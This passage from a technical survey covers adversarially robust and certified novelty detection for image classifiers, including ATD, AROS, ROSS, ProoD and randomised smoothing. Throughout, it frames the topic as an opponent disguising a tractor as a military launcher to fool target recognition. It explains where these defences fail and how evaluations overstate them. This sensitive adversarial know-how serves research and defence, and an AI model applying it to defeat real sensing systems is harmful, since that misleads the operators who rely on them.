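An opponent who wants a tractor to pass as a launcher would normally alter only the tractor. The column for attacked novel images is closer to that case, and its results are better. HAT reached 64.8% with OpenMax, a score that recalibrates the class probabilities to allow for unknown classes. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, ATOM reached 72.8%, almost the same as ATD's 73.9%. ATOM failed badly when the attacker altered familiar images, but it was not designed to resist that attack.

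These are still weak detectors. Most of the defences also did worse than the unprotected transformer when nobody was attacking.

### Generated outliers

ATD, the method in the last row, is Azizmalayeri and colleagues' own defence. They argue that a fixed collection of outliers can't cover everything a detector may meet, so they train a second network to produce more. ATD has three parts:

1. A feature extractor, which is a HAT classifier without its last layer. Its features should move little when someone perturbs the image.
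2. A generator, which turns random numbers into artificial features and tries to make them pass for familiar ones.
3. A discriminator D, which looks at a set of features and outputs the probability that they come from a familiar image. This probability is the detection score.

During training, PGD alters familiar images to lower the discriminator's output, D, and alters real outliers (pictures of food) to raise it. The discriminator learns to classify both correctly and to reject the generator's features. PGD doesn't attack the generated features, because the generator is already trained to fool the discriminator. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked them anyway, the results got worse, perhaps because these features change throughout training.

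The feature extractor was essential. When both kinds of image were attacked, replacing the HAT extractor with an ordinarily trained one lowered the AUROC from 69.3% to 2.9%. Keeping the HAT extractor but removing the discriminator's adversarial training lowered it to 51.1%.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues also checked for gradient masking, in which uninformative gradients make PGD fail. One warning sign is a black-box attack that does more damage than a white-box attack, even though the white-box attacker has more information. They made perturbations on seven other detectors and applied them to ATD. Its AUROC on attacked novel images stayed between 91% and 94%, above the 86.2% under direct attack, so this warning sign was absent. However, the transferred attacks took only a single step, so this was a fairly weak test.

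### Why the reported gains shrink

ATD's own results fell sharply in later tests. Mirzaei and Mathis (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*, attacked ATD with 1,000 steps of PGD from ten random starting points, again at 8/255 and on both kinds of image. With CIFAR-100 as the novel data, ATD's AUROC was 37.1%.

Most of the drop seems to come from the choice of novel images. The earlier average of 69.3% included handwritten digits, which look nothing like CIFAR-10. In the new tests, ATD still reached 68.1% on LSUN, a set of pictures of rooms and buildings. CIFAR-100 is harder because its pictures closely resemble those in CIFAR-10. Detecting a tractor among military vehicles is hard for the same reason.

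Other gains shrank because the first tests were too easy in other ways. ALOE was first tested with a perturbation budget of 1/255, and OSAD was tested only against attacks on the classifier. Meinke and colleagues found that ACET and ATOM were much less robust than claimed. PGD can miss successful attacks on these two defences when flat regions around the outliers leave it without a gradient to follow. ATOM's 72.8% in the retest came from PGD alone, so it may be too high.

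Mirzaei and Mathis also report FPR95, here with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the novel data.

| Detector | Accepted without attack | Accepted with both kinds of image attacked |
|---|---|---|
| ATOM | 24.0% | 96.4% |
| ALOE | 38.6% | 89.2% |
| ATD | 47.3% | 86.2% |
| RODEO | 42.9% | 81.3% |
| AROS | 39.3% | 45.2% |

In this test, the threshold is set from the familiar images' scores after the attack has lowered them, so it is more lenient than one set in advance on unaltered images. A system with a fixed threshold would accept fewer novel images but reject more of the altered familiar ones.

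Detectors that resist computed perturbations don't necessarily resist ordinary sensor noise either. When Mirzaei and Mathis added random Gaussian noise to the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images, the AUROC of the first four detectors fell to between 54% and 60%, while AROS scored 84.3%.

### Outliers close to the familiar data

RODEO, an earlier method that Mirzaei also helped develop, uses CLIP and an image generator to make artificial outliers that resemble the familiar images in style and content. Mirzaei and Mathis use a one-dimensional example to explain why such near outliers matter more under attack.

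Suppose, using invented numbers, that a detector measures a single distance from the training data. Known vehicles have distances from 0 to 9, novel objects have distances of 11 or more, and an attacker can shift any distance by 1. A cut-off at 10 handles every case, since an attacked vehicle reaches at most 10 and an attacked novel object falls no lower than 10.

Now suppose the outliers used in training all have distances of 16 or more. Any cut-off between 10 and 15 separates the training data perfectly, even under attack, so training may not settle on the correct cut-off of 10. If it settles on 14, the detector accepts unaltered novel objects with distances from 11 to 14, and an attacker can also get objects at up to 15 accepted. If the training outliers start at 11 instead, only a cut-off of 10 separates the training data under attack.

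RODEO reached an AUROC of 85.1% under attack when the novel images came from LSUN, but only 37.8% when they came from CIFAR-100. For an ATR developer, the obvious near outliers would be civilian vehicles and military vehicles outside the trained classes.

### AROS and masked gradients

AROS raised that 37.8% to 80.1%. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the novel data, Mirzaei and Mathis report a rise from 29.0% to 67.0%. The method borrows an idea from control theory, where engineers design systems that return to a resting point after a disturbance. It works in four steps:

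1. Train a classifier adversarially on familiar images and remove its last layer, which leaves a feature extractor.
2. Fit a bell-shaped distribution to the features of each class, and draw artificial outliers from its thin outer regions. This needs no real novel images.
3. Pass the features through a neural ordinary differential equation, a layer that lets them evolve over time according to a learned rule dz/dt = h(z). Training encourages the rule to have stable resting points for familiar and novel features.
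4. Pass the result to a final layer that outputs the probability of "novel". This layer has a mathematical constraint that keeps the two groups of resting points well apart.

The equation dz/dt = z − z³ is a simple rule with the right behaviour. It has stable resting points at +1, which can represent familiar inputs, and −1, which can represent novel ones. Suppose a tractor's feature starts at −1 and an attacker shifts it to −0.7. After 5 units of time, the period AROS uses, the feature has returned to −0.9999, so the attack has almost no effect on the final output.

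But if another tractor starts at −0.1, a shift of only 0.15 takes it to 0.05. The rule then moves it to 0.99, and the detector accepts it as familiar. The stability theorems that Mirzaei and Mathis use apply close to a resting point. They don't show how far a pixel change of 8/255 can move the features, or whether it can move them across the boundary.

The same example shows how the gradients could become uninformative. For a feature near −1, the rule shrinks both differences in the starting value and the attacker's gradient by a factor of about 22,000. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so a tiny gradient still works if it is accurate, but rounding errors in the solver could easily exceed it.

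Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*, studied a related stabilised network that resisted PGD well. They traced much of the resistance to the solver, an adaptive fifth-order Runge–Kutta method, which masked the gradients. The masking didn't hinder an attack that didn't use gradients. AROS also uses a fifth-order Runge–Kutta method.

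Some of the results in Mirzaei and Mathis are hard to square with genuine robustness:

- Replacing the stability loss with an ordinary one, and changing nothing else, cut the AUROC under attack from 80.1% to 17.6%. The feature extractor was the same in both versions, so changes of 8/255 can clearly move its features a long way.
- With an ordinarily trained extractor, AROS still had an AUROC of 56.7% under attack. ATD fell to 2.9% after the same substitution, though on different novel images. Ordinary features are normally very easy to manipulate.
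- Doubling the budget to 16/255 lowered the AUROC only to 70.3%.

None of these proves that the gradients were masked, since a good stabilising layer might produce similar figures. Mirzaei and Mathis also ran tests that count against masking. AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that includes a gradient-free search, lowered the AUROC only to 78.9%, and an adaptive version lowered it to 76.4%. Attacks transferred from other models at 16/255 did less damage than direct attacks, leaving AROS at 82% or more.

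The gradient-free search is weaker evidence than it may seem. It makes random changes and keeps those that improve the score, but the score barely changes near a resting point, so the search has little to guide it. The main PGD attack had a similar problem because it followed the gradient of a probability, which can vanish when the probability is extremely close to 0 or 1.

A more direct test would bypass the stabilising layer. The detector receives only the extractor's features, so an attacker could choose a picture of a real launcher and alter the tractor image until its features match the launcher's. If the match is close enough, the later layers must produce nearly the same output for both. It would also be easy to test the full system on the perturbations that defeated the version with the ordinary loss. Until an independent team tries such attacks, the 80.1% is best treated as an upper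 estimate.

Even if we take the results at face value, AROS accepts 45% of attacked CIFAR-100 images. In the harder reverse test, with CIFAR-10 images as the novel ones, it accepts 68%. Training is also slow, with the three stages taking 30 hours for CIFAR-10 and 430 hours for ImageNet on one workstation graphics card.

### A smoother loss

*Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Chang and Chen, 2025) attributes part of the difficulty to adversarial training. Attacked images make the loss change abruptly as the weights change, so training converges poorly and the features become less useful for measuring distance.

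Their remedy is sharpness-aware minimisation. Before each update, it moves the weights a short way in the direction that raises the loss most and computes the gradient there. It then applies that gradient to the original weights, which favours solutions where small changes to the weights raise the loss only slightly. The network also arranges its features in two curved spaces, one suited to compact groups and one to hierarchies. It needs no large collection of outliers.

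Li and colleagues report that this lowers FPR95 by 14.91% and raises AUROC by 7.47% compared with ATD when CIFAR-10 is the familiar data. With CIFAR-100, the improvements are 17.71% and 10.18%. These figures are averages over six conditions, one without an attack and five with different attacks. An opponent would choose whichever attack works best, and an average can improve a good deal while the worst case stays the same.

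### Adding noise to the input

The defences so far all require training a new network. ROSS, by Stoica and colleagues, works with a finished one. It starts from any existing detection score and asks how that score behaves when the image gets a little noisier:

1. Make 25 copies of the image and add different random noise to each.
2. Compute the ordinary score of every copy.
3. Take the median of the 25 scores, M. A few extreme values hardly affect it.
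4. Take the median distance of the scores from M, called the median absolute deviation, A. Stoica and colleagues expect it to be larger for novel images, because the network has not learned to behave smoothly around them.
5. Combine the two. Let Q be the value of M that 95% of held-out familiar images exceed. The final score is

S = min(Q, M) + max(0, M − Q) · (1 + 0.05/A)

An image's final score is its median, plus a bonus if the median is above Q. The bonus is larger if the image's scores are stable.

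For example, suppose there are five copies and Q is 0.90. A launcher's copies score 0.93, 0.94, 0.95, 0.96 and 0.97, so M is 0.95, A is 0.01 and the final score is 0.90 + 0.05 × 6 = 1.20. A tractor's copies score 0.70, 0.88, 0.94, 0.97 and 0.99. M is nearly as high, at 0.94, but A is 0.05, and the final score is only 0.90 + 0.04 × 2 = 0.98.

The bonus separates the two, but it doesn't change which images the detector accepts if the operator sets the threshold at Q, the natural choice. The final score is above Q exactly when the median is above Q, so the bonus can only affect acceptance at a stricter threshold. In the example, the tractor passes at 0.90 with or without the bonus.

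Stoica and colleagues tested ROSS with several base scores. ROSS performed best under attack with fDBD, the score based on distance from the classifier's decision boundaries. The table shows results for outlier attacks on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives the share of novel images accepted and the AUROC.

| Budget | fDBD alone | ROSS with fDBD |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 79.0% / 69.5% | 51.1% / 81.0% |
| 4/255 | 96.0% / 43.5% | 60.5% / 74.6% |
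| 8/255 | 99.6% / 17.9% | 82.0% / 58.8% |

The improvement at small budgets is large. At 8/255, ROSS still does better than chance, but it accepts about four in five novel images. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, it accepted 86.3% of novel images at that budget, and its AUROC was 44.7%, which is below chance.

More noise gives more protection up to a point, but it also hides the details that distinguish familiar objects from novel ones. Stoica and colleagues measured this trade-off using GEN, another of the base scores.

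| Noise level | No attack | Outlier attack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 32.2% / 91.2% | 95.7% / 18.9% |
| 0.05 | 36.1% / 89.6% | 85.4% / 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 45.8% / 84.7% | 88.1% / 54.3% |
| 0.25 | 82.1% / 58.8% | 83.9% / 50.5% |

They chose a noise level of 0.1 for their main tests as a practical balance. The AUROC under attack supports that choice, but at 0.05 the detector accepted fewer novel images, both with and without the attack. At 0.25, the attack made almost no difference because the noise had already ruined the detector.

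The attacks in these tables were also limited, because they followed the gradient of the base score on the image without noise and ignored the rest of ROSS. Stoica and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that the base score gives a precise gradient, while an attack on the noisy version must use a rough estimate. They also tried an adaptive attack that averages the gradient over random noise. It was weaker than the standard attack, leaving the AUROC about 3 points higher and the share of accepted images about 7 points lower.

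That check covered only five noisy copies, a budget of 4/255 and CIFAR-10. An attacker could average over hundreds of copies at each step, regardless of how many the defender uses, and get a much better gradient. Stoica and colleagues also report that black-box attacks could not reliably defeat ROSS within 8/255, but give no figures. The acceptance rates in the tables are therefore lower limits on what an attacker could achieve.

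ROSS increased the time per image only from 9.6 to 11.4 milliseconds, because a graphics card can process all 25 copies at once. Stoica and colleagues present it as a first line of defence and accept that stronger attacks may still require adversarial training.

Another approach is to remove the perturbation before scoring the image. AdvRAD does this with a diffusion model, which adds noise to an image and then reconstructs a clean version. Mirzaei and Mathis found that AdvRAD had an AUROC of only 61% on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 without an attack, and 49% with one. They explain that a diffusion model trained on familiar images tends to make novel images look more like them. In target recognition, cleaning a picture of a tractor this way might make it look more like a launcher.

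### Is detection easier than classification?

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting an attack is nearly as hard as classifying the altered input correctly. Letting a system refuse to answer when it can't tell whether an altered image shows a launcher or a tank therefore helps less than one might expect.

Suppose a system accepts and correctly labels an unaltered image x, and either correctly labels or rejects every version of x changed by up to ε. One can turn this system into a classifier that never rejects and resists changes of up to ε/2. Given an input u, the new classifier searches all images within ε/2 of u for one that the original system accepts, and returns the label the original system gives that image.

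If u is an altered version of x within distance ε/2, the search area around u includes x, so the search will find at least one accepted image. Any accepted image it finds is within ε/2 of u and therefore within ε of x, so its label must be correct. A system that reliably detects attacks at 8/255 would thus imply a classifier that resists attacks at 4/255.

The search is far too slow to build a better classifier in practice, but Tramèr uses it to check published claims. If a detection result implies a classifier far more robust than any known one, the test was probably too weak. Of the 13 detection defences he examined, 11 made claims that imply such a classifier.

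The theorem covers altered versions of familiar images, which have a correct label, so it doesn't directly apply to a tractor, which has none. But the same construction works for novelty detection. If a detector accepts unaltered launchers and rejects every image within ε of an unaltered tractor, we can build a new detector that accepts an input if the original accepts anything within ε/2 of it. The new detector accepts launchers with changes of up to ε/2, because the unaltered launcher is within ε/2 of the altered one. It also rejects tractors with changes of up to ε/2, because everything within ε/2 of the altered tractor is within ε of the unaltered one, where the original detector rejects every image.

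So if a detector withstands outlier attacks at 8/255, there is also one that withstands both outlier and inlier attacks at 4/255. That second detector is a robust classifier with two classes, "familiar" and "novel". Protecting a detector only against outlier attacks is therefore not much easier than robust classification, apart from the halved budget and the impractical search. The argument doesn't show that either problem is impossible, and it places no limit on a detector that works for some novel objects and fails for others.

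## What does a certified detector guarantee?

A certificate proves that no change within a stated budget can push a detector's score for a particular image above a calculated limit. If that limit is below the detector's threshold, no outlier attack within the budget can work on that image. Researchers have built certified detectors that lose almost no ordinary accuracy, but the limits are usually too high to help at a realistic threshold. In its main tests, ProoD, the best-known certified detector, was guaranteed to reject at most 0.1% of attacked novel images when its threshold accepted 95% of familiar ones.

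### An attack that nobody found

Suppose a detector accepts images that score at least 0.50 and gives a picture of a tractor 0.20. A tester attacks the picture with PGD and reaches 0.35. The highest score that any permitted change can produce is therefore at least 0.35, but it could be 0.40 or 0.90. A certificate gives an upper bound on that highest score. If the bound is 0.45, the detector will reject every permitted version of the tractor. If it is 0.70, the tester still doesn't know whether a permitted change could get the picture accepted, because PGD may have missed an attack or the bound may be too loose.

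Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, show an attack that PGD missed. They ran 200 steps of PGD from ten random starting points against a small network for handwritten digits, and the network still labelled the worst image they found as an eight. An exhaustive search then found a change within the same size limit that made the network label the digit as a two. Exhaustive methods give exact answers, but they are too slow for large networks.

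Detectors trained on outliers, such as ATOM and ACET, are especially hard to test. In *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) used 500-step attacks with five restarts, as well as attacks transferred from other models, and still warned that they might have overestimated the robustness of some methods.

### Interval bound propagation on two pixels

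The certified detectors in this section mostly rely on interval bound propagation (IBP). IBP works layer by layer, computing lower and upper bounds on the value each unit in the network can take when the pixels vary within the budget.

Take a picture of a tractor with only two pixels, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, and a budget of ε = 0.1. The network has two hidden units:

h₁ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁ + 0.5)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5)

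The ReLU function turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The output is g = −h₁ − 2.5h₂, and the network converts it into a probability that the picture is familiar, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵍ).

To find the highest possible value of a unit, IBP takes the top of the range for each input with a positive weight and the bottom for each input with a negative weight. The highest value of h₁ is therefore 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5. Both weights in the output are negative, so IBP computes the highest value of g from the lowest values of the hidden units, which gives −0.1 − 2.5 × 0.3 = −0.85.

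| Quantity | Unaltered picture | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| x₂ | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| h₁ | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| h₂ | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| g | −1.55 | −2.25 | −0.85 |
| p | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

No permitted change can raise p above 0.30, and the true maximum is 0.26. The bound is higher than the true maximum because IBP keeps only a range for each unit, without recording which pictures produce which values. It therefore combines the lowest values of h₁ and h₂, even though no single picture can produce both. The lowest value of h₁ requires x₁ to be 0.7, while the lowest value of h₂ requires it to be 0.5.

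These errors build up from layer to layer. In *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) give a small example in which the wrong class always scores at least 0.3 below the right one, so no attack can succeed. IBP cannot certify the network, because its upper bound puts the wrong class 0.6 ahead. For simplified networks without ReLU, they prove that the bounds become exponentially looser with depth when the weights are random.

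Training can make the bounds much tighter. Calculating bounds with IBP takes about as long as two ordinary passes through the network, so developers can do it at every training step and adjust the weights to reduce the bounds. However, Mao and colleagues show that weights with tight bounds must meet strict conditions, which helps explain why certified networks tend to be less accurate. When Gowal and colleagues used IBP to certify the labels of familiar CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, their best network was verifiably correct on only about 32% of them.

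### Guaranteed AUROC

A researcher who has calculated a limit for every novel test image can summarise the results as a guaranteed AUROC. It is the probability that a random familiar image, unaltered, scores above the proven limit for a random novel image. Suppose a picture of a launcher scores 0.80, and there are two tractors:

| | Unaltered score | Best attack found | Proven limit |
|---|---|---|---|
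| Tractor A | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Tractor B | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.83 |

The launcher scores above tractor A in every column. It also scores above tractor B before the attack and after the best attack anyone found, but not above the proven limit of 0.83. The pair of the launcher and tractor B therefore counts towards the ordinary AUROC and the AUROC under attack, but not towards the guaranteed AUROC. The true worst-case AUROC lies between the AUROC under attack and the guaranteed AUROC.

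Papers normally report a guaranteed AUROC of 0% for any network without a certificate, because the only known limit on its confidence is 100%. This means that nobody has proved a better guarantee, not that every attack succeeds.

### GOOD and its cost in accuracy

Bitterwolf and colleagues were the first to train a classifier to have provably low confidence around ordinary novel photographs. Earlier proofs had covered only regions far from the training data and the surroundings of random noise. In their method, called GOOD, IBP limits how far each logit can rise above each of the others. If uₖₗ is the largest possible lead of class k over class l, with uₖₖ = 0, then

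confidence ≤ maxₖ 1 / Σₗ exp(−uₖₗ)

With three classes, for example, if no class's score can lead another's by more than 1, the confidence cannot exceed 58%. During training, GOOD reduces these leads around a large collection of outliers while the network learns the familiar classes in the usual way.

One test image showed a chimpanzee, which is not one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. A network trained with ordinary outlier exposure had low confidence on the image but became overconfident after a change of at most 0.01 per pixel, or about two and a half brightness steps. Bitterwolf and colleagues proved that the GOOD network's confidence would stay below 22.7% after any change within that limit. The lowest possible confidence with ten classes is 10%.

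The collection of outliers also contained some pictures of CIFAR-10 classes, such as dogs and ships. Forcing low confidence around those pictures also lowers confidence on the CIFAR-10 images themselves. A version called GOOD₈₀ therefore applies the worst-case penalty only to the easiest 80% of outliers in each batch, while GOOD₁₀₀ applies it to all outliers.

| Familiar images | Novel images | Version and budget | AUROC, no attack | Guaranteed AUROC |
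|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | GOOD₁₀₀, 0.01 | 70.0% | 54.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | GOOD₈₀, 0.01 | 85.6% | 42.3% |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | GOOD₁₀₀, 0.03 | 99.7% | 98.1% |
| Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 in grey | GOOD₁₀₀, 0.3 | 100% | 99.4% |
| Handwritten digits | Handwritten letters | GOOD₁₀₀, 0.3 | 99.0% | 3.3% |

The house-number test shows that a certificate can be very strong, since its budget of 0.03 is almost 8/255, but the photographs in that test look nothing like house numbers. Handwritten letters look a lot like digits, and the guarantee almost disappears for them, although the detector separates unaltered letters from digits extremely well. The budget of 0.3 is very large, so the 3.3% figure is weak evidence about smaller changes.

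GOOD₈₀ labelled 90.1% of familiar CIFAR-10 images correctly, the same share as a normally trained network of the same design. That compares well with networks that certify the labels of familiar images. Bitterwolf and colleagues cite one with 71.2% accuracy at a budget of 2/255.

GOOD's guarantee requires a fairly shallow network, because IBP bounds become too loose in deep ones. An ordinary ResNet, without this restriction, reaches about 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10. According to Meinke and colleagues, the GOOD network also takes up more memory than a much deeper ResNet-50. When they tried the method on the hundred classes of CIFAR-100, accuracy stayed below 25%.

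### ProoD adds a small certified network

Meinke and colleagues avoided this cost by certifying only part of the system. ProoD consists of an ordinary classifier and a separate discriminator, a small network that estimates the probability p(x) that the input is familiar. If qᵧ(x) is the classifier's probability for class y, and there are K classes, the system's output is

Pᵧ(x) = p(x) · qᵧ(x) + (1 − p(x)) / K

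When the discriminator assigns probability 1 to the input being in-distribution, the output is the classifier's. When it assigns probability 0, each of the K classes gets probability 1/K.

The classifier's probability qᵧ(x) can't be more than 1, even if an attack has fooled it completely. Putting 1 in its place gives

Pᵧ(x) ≤ p(x) + (1 − p(x)) / K = ((K − 1)/K) · p(x) + 1/K

The right-hand side increases with p(x). If IBP proves that p(x) can't exceed some maximum p within the budget, the same formula therefore limits the confidence for every permitted change:

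confidence ≤ ((K − 1)/K) · p + 1/K

The two-pixel network had a certified maximum of p = 0.30. With K = 10 classes, the confidence cannot exceed 0.9 × 0.30 + 0.1 = 0.37. The bound doesn't depend on the classifier, which can therefore be any size and depth.

With only three classes, such as tank, personnel carrier and launcher, the same discriminator gives a confidence limit of 0.53, and no discriminator could bring the limit below 0.33. The bound limits only the system's confidence and doesn't stop an attacker from choosing the label. ProoD multiplies all the class probabilities by the same factor and adds the same amount to each, so their order doesn't change. If an attacker makes the classifier prefer "launcher", the system will still output "launcher".

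Meinke and colleagues train the discriminator first, using IBP to limit its output around outliers, and then freeze it while they train the classifier. The discriminator has only five layers and takes up 11 megabytes. The larger ones they tried didn't give better guarantees. They can also add a discriminator to a finished classifier without retraining the classifier. On CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as the novel data, this reduced the guaranteed AUROC only from 46.1% to 44.7%, so the method could be practical for a system already in service.

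The negative output weights also prevent overconfidence far from the training data. Hidden units with a ReLU can't be negative, so when they grow, the output g falls. If we multiply both pixels in the example by 10, h₁ becomes 0, h₂ becomes 9.5 and g drops to −23.75, which makes p practically zero. Meinke and colleagues prove that the confidence tends to 1/K in any direction where at least one unit in the last hidden layer keeps growing. They found no direction where this condition failed.

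### How much ProoD can prove

The classifier in ProoD was 94.99% accurate on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.01% for an ordinary network. On Restricted ImageNet, which consists of larger photographs of nine types of animal, ProoD's classifier was 97.25% accurate and the ordinary network 96.34%. The table gives the AUROC for a budget of 0.01.

| Familiar images | Novel images | No attack | Best attack found | Guaranteed |
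|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 89.8% | 46.8% | 46.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers (SVHN) | 98.3% | 54.1% | 53.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Classrooms | 100% | 59.7% | 58.3% |
| Restricted ImageNet | Flowers | 96.9% | 58.0% | 57.5% |
| Restricted ImageNet | Aircraft | 99.8% | 67.9% | 67.4% |
| Restricted ImageNet | Cars | 99.9% | 66.2% | 65.7% |

The guaranteed figures are low because the detector resists attacks poorly. With CIFAR-100 as the novel data, an attack makes a novel image score at least as high as a familiar one in more than half of pairings. The guaranteed figures are very close to those for the best attack, so a better method of calculating bounds would hardly improve them.

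Ordinary outlier exposure does far worse, however, with an AUROC below 3% under the same attacks in every row of the table. For CIFAR-10, ProoD's proven AUROCs for house numbers and classrooms were higher than the AUROCs of ATOM and ACET under attack, which have no proof behind them. ProoD's guaranteed AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 was still 39.2% at 8/255, a larger budget than the one used in training.

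It was much weaker with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data. There the guaranteed AUROC was 17.3% against CIFAR-10 and 19.7% against house numbers.

### Why the threshold is still a problem

Meinke and colleagues also calculated a guaranteed FPR95, the largest share of novel images that any attack within the budget could make the detector accept. On CIFAR-10, it was 99.9% for CIFAR-100 images and 100% for house numbers, classrooms and smooth noise. Without an attack, ProoD accepted 48.0% of the CIFAR-100 images, 9.1% of the house numbers, and 0% of the classrooms and smooth noise.

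The attacks got at least 98.7% of the images from each of the four sources past the threshold, so these failures aren't just a weakness in the proof. Meinke and colleagues conclude that no current method, including their own, can give useful bounds on the false positive rate.

A correction to the discriminator is probably part of the reason. Its training gives equal weight to familiar images and attacked outliers, which lowers its scores for familiar images too. To restore performance on images that haven't been attacked, Meinke and colleagues add a constant to g (3 for CIFAR-10). In the two-pixel example, adding 3 would raise the certified maximum from 0.30 to 0.90 and the limit on the confidence from 0.37 to 0.91. Many familiar images have a higher confidence than that, so the AUROC can stay above 50%. But the threshold depends on the least confident 5% of familiar images, and an attacked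 image only needs a higher confidence than those to be accepted.

The discriminator on its own does give some protection at the threshold. The table compares it with the full system on Restricted ImageNet.

| Novel images | ProoD, no attack | ProoD, guaranteed | Discriminator alone, no attack | Discriminator alone, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 18.5% | 100% | 59.2% | 65.2% |
| Aircraft | 0.5% | 100% | 51.0% | 67.8% |
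| Cars | 0.0% | 100% | 51.7% | 63.7% |

A system that used the discriminator as a separate check would provably reject at least 36% of the car pictures under attack. But it would accept about half of the unaltered ones, nearly all of which ProoD rejects. Requiring an image to pass both this check and ProoD's would keep the guarantee, but the system would reject more familiar images, because each check rejects some of them.

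### What the proof doesn't cover

Each limit applies to one unaltered picture and the permitted changes to it. The tester has that picture, but a deployed system receives only the altered one. A guaranteed AUROC of 65.7% on cars therefore combines a proof about 400 test pictures with the statistical assumption that future pictures will be similar. An opponent who can choose which tractor to use, or build a new object, can violate that assumption.

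ProoD also needs suitable outliers for training. For outliers, the CIFAR networks used a large collection of general photographs, and the Restricted ImageNet network used the ImageNet pictures that don't show its nine types of animal. The guarantees carried over to pictures of cars and aircraft, but cars look very different from dogs and insects. Meinke and colleagues found flowers harder to certify, because some of the familiar pictures show insects sitting on flowers. The results for letters and digits suggest that the guarantees might be much weaker for civilian vehicles among military ones.

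Inlier attacks remain possible, so a small change to a real launcher could still make ProoD reject it. Meinke and colleagues chose to certify only novel images because making a classifier robust around familiar ones usually reduces its accuracy. They also combined their discriminator with an adversarially trained classifier, and detection of attacked novel images improved in every test. That combination makes labels on familiar images harder to change, but it doesn't prove that the detector will accept those images.

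The certificates also assume a limit on the change to each pixel, which a printed panel or a wooden replica doesn't respect.

### A certificate for familiar images

Certified classifiers are more common than certified detectors, but they don't necessarily protect against novel objects. Sehwag and colleagues tested whether they do, using a network for handwritten digits. The network was trained with mathematical bounds, similar in purpose to IBP, to stop changes of up to 0.1 per pixel from altering a digit's label. They attacked it with the same budget and a randomly chosen target class.

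| Starting image | Attacks that produced the chosen digit |
|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (familiar) | 0.6% |
| Internet photographs | 58.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 67.2% |
| VOC12 | 68.7% |
| ImageNet | 72.1% |
| Gaussian noise | 79.0% |

The network's mean confidence was 97% on the ImageNet pictures that received the chosen label, so most of them would have passed a confidence threshold.

The proof covers only small changes to digits, so none of this contradicts it. Similarly, a certificate that no change within 8/255 can get an image of a tank classified as a launcher would not apply to an image of a tractor.

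The effect was weaker on CIFAR-10, where the success rate rose from 15.1% for familiar images to 29.1% for noise. That network's certified training used a budget of 2/255 and the attack used 8/255, so even the changes to familiar images exceeded the range it was trained for. The network was also only 66.2% accurate on unaltered images, which suggests that such networks were hard to train on realistic pictures at the time.

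### Certificates from random noise

Randomised smoothing can certify a network of any design. The system adds random noise to many copies of the image and gives the most common answer. According to *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), if the network gives that answer for a share p of all possible noisy copies, with p above one half, no change with a Euclidean size below

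R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter it. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The answer doesn't have to be right for the proof to work, so for a detector the two possible answers can simply be "accept" and "reject". If σ is 0.25 and the detector rejects at least 99% of the noisy copies of a tractor, it will keep rejecting the tractor after any change smaller than 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58.

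A certified radius of 0.58 protects against only small changes. A change of that Euclidean size, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a small colour image, would move each value by fewer than three brightness steps. Changing every value by 8/255 gives a Euclidean size of 1.74, three times the certified radius.

Nobody can test every noisy copy, so the tester estimates p from a sample, and the certificate holds only with high probability. The certificate applies to the vote over noisy copies, not to the original detector. The sample has to be large, often thousands of copies. ROSS, the defence by Stoica and colleagues, uses only 25 copies and has no certificate.

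*Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues, 2020) was the first paper to apply smoothing certificates to Dirichlet-based models. These networks output an amount of evidence for each class instead of just a probability, and little total evidence suggests a novel input. The paper also describes attacks on the evidence, meant to make novel inputs look familiar or familiar ones look novel. Meinke and colleagues point out that even without an attack, these models detected novel inputs less well than the best alternatives.

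Smoothing can also help with inlier attacks. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*, calculate how large a change has to be before the average confidence in a class can fall below a chosen level. If that level is the detector's threshold, the result would prove that no smaller change can make the detector reject a real launcher. They tested the method on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so it works with large images and many classes.

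### DISTRO and an overstated guarantee

*Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Franco, Korth and colleagues, 2023) extends ProoD with a diffusion model that removes noise from the image before it reaches the classifier. The resulting system, DISTRO, keeps ProoD's discriminator and therefore its bound. On CIFAR-10, averaged over several sets of novel images, the two systems have practically the same guaranteed AUROC against changes of up to 0.01 per pixel, 59.5% for DISTRO and 59.6% for ProoD.

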